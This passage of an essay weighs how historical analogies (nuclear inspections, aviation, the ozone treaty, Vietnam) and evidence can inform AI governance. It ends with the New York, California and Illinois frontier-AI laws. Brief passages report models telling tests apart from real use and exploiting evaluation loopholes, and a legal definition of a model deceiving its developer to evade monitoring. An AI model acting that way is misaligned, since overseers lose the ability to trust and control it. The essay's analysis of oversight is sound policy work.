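|---|---|---|
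| Removing chips from a declared data centre | Diverting material from a declared plant | No known attempt to divert a significant quantity under comprehensive safeguards |
| Building a secret data centre | Building a secret nuclear facility | The older safeguards missed such facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria |
| Training a forbidden model on declared chips | Misusing a declared plant | Partly relevant, but the nuclear methods rely on measuring material |
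| Copying the weights of a model | None | None |

Even the first row is hard to interpret. States may have left declared material alone because they feared detection, or because a secret facility seemed a better route. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA developed Additional Protocols, stronger agreements that give inspectors access to many more places. Baker reports no known major failure under these agreements but calls them nearly untested against secret weapons work. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under one, and inspectors did discover undeclared activity there.

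### The case that verification is feasible

Despite these gaps, Baker is cautiously optimistic about one type of agreement, on training runs that require very large numbers of specialised chips. He proposes building a mechanism into the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of what they have done, and having inspectors check that the mechanism is present and working.

He then takes the likely objections one at a time and looks for a nuclear system that overcame a comparable one:

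- States may not want to reveal where their data centres are. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.
- Companies may fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. But Russian and American inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles under soft covers that hid the design.
- Inspections may cost too much. Baker's rough estimates put the direct cost close to or below what states accept for nuclear inspections.
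- Governments may reject such an intrusive system as unprecedented. But nuclear inspections began with research reactors and expanded over decades.

His conclusion depends on preparations that nobody had completed when he wrote. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the work done on them, and governments would have to start with a limited system that they could later strengthen. Baker, Kulp and colleagues have since proposed six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

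Comparing obstacles one by one is a much better use of history than asking whether AI is like nuclear weapons. But different nuclear systems overcame different obstacles. American and Soviet inspectors worked close to military secrets, but visited a limited number of sites and mostly counted and measured large objects. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear facilities in dozens of countries, but the nuclear powers do not let it inspect their warheads. An AI agreement might have to cover commercial data centres in many countries, some of which also do secret military work. No past system has faced that combination, so Baker's evidence that each difficulty is manageable does not show that they are all manageable together.

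### Telling uses apart without exposing secrets

Political scientists who compared arms control across 24 weapon technologies found that two properties of a technology affect whether inspection is acceptable. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. The other is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspecting a widely used technology also reveals much about other things.

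Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The fairly clear line that Klyman and Piliero describe appears once inspectors are inside a facility and can measure the enrichment. But nuclear technology has few uses, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing the rest of their armies or industries. Drones and cyber weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian technology, but the technology behind them has many uses, and states have reached almost no agreements to limit technologies of that kind.

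AI seems to belong with drones and cyber weapons, which would lower the prospects for an AI inspectorate. However, the comparison covered complete weapons and the platforms that carry them, not components such as computer chips. Large clusters of advanced chips have fewer uses than AI as a whole, so inspecting them might expose less.

The uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the Americans proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space-launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections. Better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and a more equal balance of forces also helped.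 If chip makers could build a reliable record of use into their chips, that might make a similar difference for AI.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better monitoring can create a new problem. If inspectors used AI to analyse the logs from a rival's data centre, they would be better able to spot a hidden training run, but they could also infer more about the rival's legitimate secrets, so the rival might agree to share less. Daley recalls that in 1963 Moscow offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from seismologists. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

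He also thinks countries' interests may differ between AI and nuclear weapons. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. If a country believed that a lead in AI would last and prove decisive, it would have little reason to accept monitoring, even if the monitoring technology were perfect.

### Aviation's many small lessons

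Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that researchers also often compare AI to aviation. The evidence about causes is much better in aviation because airlines operate more than 30 million flights a year, thousands of nearly identical aircraft fly the same routes, and investigators can usually recover flight recorders after a crash.

The effect of a single device can be especially clear. Airliners carry systems that detect a possible collision and tell one pilot to climb and the other to descend. Engineers can simulate recorded encounters between aircraft with and without the device, which comes close to observing both Y₁ and Y₀ if pilots react as the simulation assumes. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, after one crew obeyed the device and the other obeyed an air traffic controller who contradicted it. The device worked,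 but its benefit depended on a clear rule about whom to obey, and international rules have since become more explicit.

The effect of incident reporting is less certain. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. Two years later the American government set up a confidential system in which pilots report mistakes to NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish them. Many reports have led to specific repairs, so the system has almost certainly prevented some accidents. Nobody can say how many, because engines, radar and training also improved in the same decades.

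A reporting system for AI would have one advantage over aviation's, because a company that keeps good logs can rerun a failure on an exact copy of the model. But a lesson about an AI model would stay useful for much less time than a lesson about an aircraft type, which stays in service for decades. AI accidents can also be harder to identify than plane crashes, because people may not notice an AI system's bad advice or may disagree about whether it counts as an accident.

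Even in aviation, experience with familiar faults did not prevent disaster from a new one. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and Boeing changed the software. Learning from accidents worked only because the world could survive the first two. It would probably make everyday AI products safer too, but it is not a reliable way to prevent an AI catastrophe that nobody would get a chance to learn from.

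### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every UN member has joined, and CFC production has almost ended. The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, is slowly recovering.

The evidence that CFCs damage the ozone layer is very strong. Chemists proposed the reaction in 1974 and confirmed it in laboratories, and aircraft later measured chlorine compounds rising where ozone fell. It is less certain that the Montreal Protocol caused the fall in CFC production. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments made the cuts of the late 1980s largely because they were worth making even without the treaty. That explanation is less plausible for the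 later phase-out in poorer countries, which received money from a fund set up under the treaty and would have faced trade restrictions outside it.

In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and his colleagues simulated a world without controls on CFCs. It lost two thirds of its ozone by 2065. The chemistry is solid, but the estimate also assumes that CFC production would have kept growing by 3 per cent a year, which is a guess about what companies and governments would have done.

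The Montreal Protocol was easier to operate partly because anyone with suitable instruments can detect CFCs in the air without entering a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Dangerous AI development releases nothing comparable, since a forbidden training run uses electricity and gives off heat much as a permitted one does.

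The second condition was that companies could sell a substitute. A new refrigerant could do nearly the same job as the old one at a tolerable cost. AI has no obvious substitute that would give companies and armies most of what they want without the danger. But substitutes do not have to exist before regulation. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. Regulation, or the expectation of it, helped create the substitutes it depended on. Strict rules might similarly encourage companies to develop safer kinds of AI, though nobody knows whether those would be as useful.

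Climate negotiators followed the ozone model, with a general convention in 1992 and then a protocol with binding limits, agreed in Kyoto in 1997. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising, though they might have risen faster without the protocol. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy and had no cheap replacements yet, so the negotiators could not easily reproduce the conditions that had helped the ozone treaty succeed.

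### Whether good evidence requires low stakes

The best-understood cases may seem bound to be the least useful, because if a failure could end civilisation, there will not be many failures to study. The evidence from aviation is excellent because aircraft crashed many times, and each crash killed at most a few hundred people. Nuclear war more closely resembles the worst fears about AI, and nobody has data on how to recover from one.

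Dangers with very high stakes can sometimes be studied well. Losing most of the ozone layer would have harmed people everywhere, but scientists could study the danger because the damage built up gradually, followed known chemistry and appeared in measurements years before the worst could happen. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the 20th century, but the deaths came in many separate outbreaks, which gave doctors excellent evidence that vaccination prevented it. Low stakes do not guarantee good evidence either. For example, it is difficult to trace harms to social media.

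A cause can be measured when the harm recurs or builds up slowly, as some of the harm from AI may. AI-assisted fraud happens every day, so governments can learn which rules reduce it. A sudden catastrophe from a single system would not give them that chance, so they would have to rely on evidence about earlier steps, such as whether inspectors can detect a forbidden activity.

Baker reports that a worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The network works because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground and can release radioactive particles into the air. Before copying the network for AI, a government would need to find a signal that a dangerous training run could not avoid producing.

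## What analogies can do without identifying a cause, and what evidence can replace them

AI inspectors can get ideas about what to look for from the network that detects nuclear tests, even if nobody knows how many tests it has prevented. Hatz argues that much of the nuclear analogy's value is of this kind. She reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and defends the analogy against critics who reject it because the two technologies are so different.

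### How the review chose its 43 works

Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she found. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew on the nuclear domain. She sorted them into four problem areas: the early development of transformative technologies, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

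She excluded works that made no explicit recommendation for AI. This makes sense in a review of lessons, but it could exclude work by a scholar who studied nuclear history closely and concluded that it supports no recommendation. The 43 works therefore cannot show how often studying nuclear history closely produces useful lessons, just as a set of successful treaties cannot show how often treaties succeed.

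Hatz acknowledges that history offers no counterfactuals, but she argues that many of the works use the analogy between AI and nuclear technology in ways that do not require the two to be closely alike. In these works, the analogy supplies concepts, serves as a warning or widens the range of policies people are willing to consider.

### Concepts, warnings and bold ideas

Some writers on AI have adapted the vocabulary that nuclear strategists developed for rivals who can destroy each other. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which no state dares to seek dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage its AI infrastructure. Readers can understand this idea without knowing whether nuclear deterrence ever prevented a war. But the claim that the threat of sabotage would deter states is a prediction, and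 it assumes that a state would notice a rival's decisive project in time and be able to disable it. The history of nuclear missiles provides little evidence for either assumption.

A borrowed concept is more useful when someone turns it into a model with explicit assumptions. One model in Hatz's review combines the logic of an arms race with that of a race for patents, and finds that investment in safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. To see how, suppose that a safety technique halves the chance that a new system causes a disaster, from 4 to 2 per cent, but the developer feels so reassured that it deploys three systems instead of one. (The figures are illustrative.) The chance of at least one disaster rises:

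1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

The arithmetic shows that safety work can backfire, but not that AI developers would react in this way.

Saying that a policy will not work is a causal claim, even though warnings seem to require less evidence than recommendations. Ord, for example, argues that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems. Soviet spies obtained secrets from Los Alamos, the main atomic bomb laboratory, and he expects key ideas about AI to leak at a similar rate even under equally tight security. Los Alamos is enough to show that strict secrecy can fail, but predicting the rate of leaks requires more evidence. Los Alamos leaked partly through a few scientists who sympathised with the Soviet Union, and an AI laboratory might have more such people or none.

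Some researchers also cite the Baruch Plan as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. But if Stalin would have refused any offer, the plan's unfairness did not cause it to fail.

Hatz also counts it as a lesson when scholars find that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. Sceptics need to know why inspections worked for nuclear technology to reach that conclusion about them, just as supporters of an IAEA for AI do to make their case.

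A poorly supported warning can still be worth heeding if doing so requires little sacrifice. If Ord is wrong about leaks, developers who start safety work early will lose little. But diplomats who wrongly conclude from 1946 that international control is hopeless may give up an agreement they could have had.

Analogies hold up best when they are used to suggest options people might not otherwise consider. Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, show that serious people once considered giving an international body control of a dangerous technology. Researchers have revived the idea for AI, and it deserves examination whatever its record. But Hatz also says the history helps to legitimise such proposals. This is a form of persuasion, because a president's support in 1946 makes an idea more respectable but no more likely to work.

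Relying on one analogy can also limit what people consider. Someone who thinks only of the atomic bomb will think of treaties, secret laboratories and scarce materials. Someone who starts from medicines will think of trials before sale, and someone who starts from banking will think of supervisors who can order a firm to hold larger reserves. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws partly on product safety law. Starting from several unrelated comparisons takes little effort.

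### How the Korean War shaped decisions about Vietnam

Officials under pressure seldom use analogies so cautiously. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South. He used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to test sceptics' claim that leaders mention history only to justify decisions they have already made.

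He described six tasks for which policymakers use analogies: defining the situation, judging the stakes, finding a response, and assessing each option's chance of success, moral rightness and dangers.

Khong concluded that the Korean War influenced the decisions most. In Korea, a communist north had invaded the south, and American troops had driven the invaders back. By analogy, Vietnam was also a case of outside aggression that American troops could stop. But Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached the Chinese border. Khong argued that fear of another Chinese intervention explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing over the much heavier attacks some of his generals wanted. A general wish to resist communism would not explain that choice.

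George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam was not South Korea. The Korean War had begun with an open invasion, South Korea had a stable government, and the United States had a UN mandate. Ball thought France was the better comparison, since it had lost its war in Vietnam after the battle of Dien Bien Phu in 1954. His colleagues found reasons why the United States was different from France, and most of them kept relying on the Korean analogy.

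Khong explained this with findings from psychology that people tend to choose a past case that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, then interpret new information to fit it. Ball was right about the war, but one correct forecast does not show that he had a better method. Khong's conclusion is also a causal claim about a small number of decisions. Advisers may have found Korea convincing because they already favoured intervention, although the fear of China is harder to explain this way.

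### A routine for checking analogies

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May sought to help officials avoid such mistakes. They recommended first separating what is known about a situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then listing the similarities and differences between the present case and the past one. They also advised officials to find out how the situation developed before asking what to do about it.

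Neustadt and May based one further step on a question asked at a meeting about influenza. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. As they considered vaccinating the whole country, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what new information would make them stockpile the vaccine instead. His colleagues did not pursue the question. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and the government stopped the programme that December after reports that some recipients had developed a rare paralysing disorder.

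This routine works best among people who want to get the answer right. In 2018, Claudia Schwarz-Plaschg, who studies the politics of science, examined a more contentious setting, the debate over nanotechnology. People compared nanotechnology to asbestos, which suggests a hidden danger to health, and to genetically modified organisms, which can suggest a useful product that the public may reject. She argued that analogies stimulate and restrict the imagination, and that people use them to justify particular assessments, funding decisions and rules. An official should also ask who proposed the comparison and what it would justify.

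### The routine applied to a Manhattan Project for AI

Neustadt and May's routine suits the US-China commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. Some facts are known: the original project took about three years to produce a bomb and cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and companies, not governments, now develop the leading AI models. It is unclear how long the United States could keep its methods secret or stay ahead of China. Supporters of the proposal presume that a state programme would be faster than the companies and that whoever acquires advanced AI first will keep a decisive advantage.

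| | Manhattan Project | A state AI programme | What this affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Fear that Germany would build the bomb first | Fear that China will take the lead | Political support |
| Likeness | Hard-to-make uranium and plutonium | Hard-to-make chips | Which factories matter most |
| Difference | No company would have paid for it | Companies already invest enormous sums | Whether public money speeds anything up |
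| Difference | A clear goal, a bomb that explodes | No agreed finish line | Whether anyone can tell when to stop |
| Difference | A weapon with one main use | A technology with uses throughout the economy | The cost of secrecy |

The difference in funding weakens the proposal most. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Manhattan Project shows that a government can achieve a great deal by paying for work that nobody else would fund, but AI does not obviously need that help. A supporter would have to name something else the companies lack, such as protection from foreign spies or quick permission to build power stations. The government could provide either without running the research itself.

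The Manhattan Project began after scientists urged the American government to build an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but nearly everyone else stayed, and the Americans used the bombs against Japan.

The sponsors of any new project should therefore start with Alexander's question and say what discovery about Chinese AI would lead them to slow down or stop. If no discovery would, they have reasons other than fear of China.

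The routine identifies a presumption on which the whole proposal depends, and someone can now look for evidence about it. It does not show how much faster a state programme would be.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

Such evidence may take years to arrive. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful measures, but those that wait may leave society exposed. Their review finds robust evidence for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. Evidence about risks from future systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

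*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make evidence harder to get. Companies disclose what suits them. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many researchers have received money from the firms that regulation would affect.

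Casper and colleagues think that unprecedented dangers are especially easy to overlook. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. At 95 per cent confidence, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent per flight. Even the whole shuttle fleet's 24 successful flights are compatible with a rate of up to about 12 per cent.

As with nuclear war, the record may never be long enough to prove that a rule makes a rare disaster less likely. Suppose, again for illustration, that a rule costs $1 billion a year and the disaster would cost $500 billion. The rule is worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points, for example from 1 per cent to just under 0.8. It would take almost 1,500 years without the disaster for the evidence to favour 0.8 over 1 per cent by odds of 20 to 1, so a government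 that waits for that kind of evidence has in effect decided never to act.

Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two types of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register their largest models, assess risks or report incidents. These rules produce the missing information, so weak evidence is a reason to adopt them sooner. Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures and found that in February 2025 the United States fully met only one, having a government institute for AI safety.

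They call the downside of registering models "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI to society. But a large danger does not justify a rule that does nothing to reduce it. A better defence is that officials might learn something from registration that would change a later decision. If they would do the same thing whatever a report contained, collecting it would waste everyone's time.

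Much of their argument also relies on historical analogy. They print three calls for caution about regulation and ask readers to guess which concerned AI and which concerned tobacco or climate change. The quotations are hard to tell apart, which shows that an industry could use such language to delay rules, but the same reply may not be right each time. When the tobacco quotation appeared in 1965, researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, while the evidence about AI's worst dangers is much thinner.

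Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote in 2024 that any highly committal policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's goals were too vague and that several authors had not disclosed their ties to technology companies. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. By 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy also wanted governments to generate evidence. They favoured testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release and legal protection for good-faith outside research into flaws. They too warned that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty.

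They also suggested that governments agree in advance how they would respond to particular findings. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two years and someone who expects it in 30 could then support the same plan, since it would take effect only if the evidence appeared. Process rules do not settle the main remaining disagreement, which is over strict limits on what developers may build.

### Policies that work in many possible futures

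A government can also choose a policy without predicting which future will occur. In the early 2000s, Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts cannot agree on how likely different futures are. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy and test it again.

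One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would have done. The scores in this example are invented, and higher scores are better.

| Policy | AI risks stay mild | Accidents are frequent | AI becomes extremely dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 60 | 0 | 80 |
| Strict limits on training | 50 | 65 | 80 | 50 |
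| Incident reports and a power to halt training | 90 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

Incident reports combined with a power to halt training never do very badly, so a cautious government might choose them without deciding which future is most likely.

The scores still rest on causal assumptions. A score of 60 in the most dangerous future is only right if the reports would arrive in time and officials would be willing to act on them. If both assumptions were wrong and the score fell to 10, the policy's largest regret would rise to 70. Strict limits become the safer choice once the score falls below 30. The exercise therefore shows that the most important question is whether a warning would come early enough to be useful.

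RAND researchers have used the method with water agencies in the American West, which have detailed models of how rivers and reservoirs behave. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will affect society, so the results would depend more on the analysts' assumptions.

A less formal method is backcasting, in which people imagine a desirable future and work out how the world could get there. RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to current decisions, combined backcasting with historical case studies at a one-day workshop in June 2024. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 participants, including business leaders and two former members of Congress, imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 about how AI had helped humanity flourish. They then heard about machines that displaced workers, the slow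 spread of electricity and the monopolies of the late 19th century, and revised their stories.

In the morning, the groups mostly criticised the scenarios they had received and described fairly familiar paths. In the afternoon, they discussed more distant possibilities, such as how to rebuild institutions that date from the 20th century. The organisers think the history helped.

This is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and the participants might have thought more broadly on a second attempt whatever the lunchtime talk was about. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally evaluate the effect, and they suggest comparing workshops with and without history. The workshop also set aside disasters to concentrate on hopeful outcomes, so participants did not test the policies they discussed against the futures in which those policies would be most likely to fail.

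### Testing a mechanism before relying on it

Researchers can sometimes test parts of a policy before anyone adopts it. In the late 1950s physicists calculated that a country could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which would make a ban on such tests harder to enforce. To test this, American scientists set off a nuclear explosion in a salt dome in Mississippi in 1964, and two years later a much smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity weakened the seismic signal about 70-fold.

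The experiment showed that this form of cheating could work, at least for a small explosion in salt. It did not show whether any government would try it, or whether anyone could dig a cavity large enough to hide a much bigger test.

Engineers could test AI inspections in a similar way. One team could hide forbidden training runs among a data centre's ordinary work while another team tried to find them. If the inspectors found all 30 hidden runs, the result would rule out, by the 95 per cent standard, a miss rate above about 10 per cent for runs hidden in that way. This might take a few months, whereas a record of real violations could take decades to accumulate. A government with more money and time might still find a better hiding place, so the inspectors would need to be tested against new opponents regularly.

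Small tests are less reliable when they measure an AI model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A chip cannot detect an inspection and change its power consumption in response, so tests of hardware controls should carry over to real use better than tests of model behaviour.

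### Laws that produce their own evidence

Legislators can make a policy easier to evaluate by the way they introduce it. In the late 1990s the Mexican government began paying poor families who sent their children to school and took them to clinics. It did not have enough money to start everywhere at once, so it chose at random which of 506 villages would start first. In 320 villages families could receive payments from 1998, while the other 186 waited until around the end of 1999. Researchers compared the two groups in the meantime and found that the payments increased school enrolment.

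Some features of new American laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) help with measurement. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). The act requires the largest developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks.

The act also specifies in advance what counts as a failure. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists four types of "critical safety incident":

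- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

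A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. From January 2028, a state office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed and recommend any changes to the law.

Naming the outcomes beforehand prevents officials from later picking whichever figure has improved. But incidents this serious may be very rare. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, might not qualify unless OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. Suppose New York would receive an average of two reports a year if the law had no effect. Chance alone would produce one report or none in 41 per cent of years, so a drop from two to one would be almost no evidence that the law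 had worked. If the act also covered less serious incidents and the number fell from 200 to 100, chance would not plausibly explain the drop.

The published summaries will be anonymous and combined, partly to protect trade secrets and security, so outside researchers may be unable to tell which developer improved. The state office could publish a rate per hour of agent activity without naming developers, but it would first have to collect data on those hours.

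Of the three states with frontier AI safety laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It may seem that researchers could estimate the audits' effect by comparing Illinois with the other two states.

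That comparison would show very little, because the states regulate the same companies. The New York and California laws have the same scope, including their thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) finds all three laws very similar apart from the audits and sees them as an emerging national standard in practice. If an audit for Illinois leads a developer to repair its model, users in California benefit too, so difference-in-differences would miss the effect.

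The reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Researchers cannot learn much from this difference either, because a company that has to prepare a report for New York within three days will probably send it to California at about the same time.

Comparing developers would be better than comparing states. If Illinois had drawn lots to decide which large developers to audit in 2028 and which in 2029, researchers could have compared the two groups for a year. But there are few such developers, whereas Mexico had 506 villages. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose the three that are audited first, so even if audits had no effect, all three audited companies would do better than all three of the others one time in 20. With eight companies, split evenly, the equivalent result would occur by chance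 one time in 70.

The audits will also measure compliance rather than safety. Auditors must check whether a developer has met the law's requirements for its safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

Auditors could learn more by running a randomized experiment inside a company. Suppose a developer trains and tests its agents in 200 separate computing environments. Auditors could choose 100 at random, examine them closely and have the developer repair any weaknesses, then count how often agents break the rules in each group over the next month. For the comparison to be fair, the developer would have to monitor all 200 equally well. Engineers would also be tempted to make the same repairs everywhere, which would improve safety but make the audits look less effective than they were.
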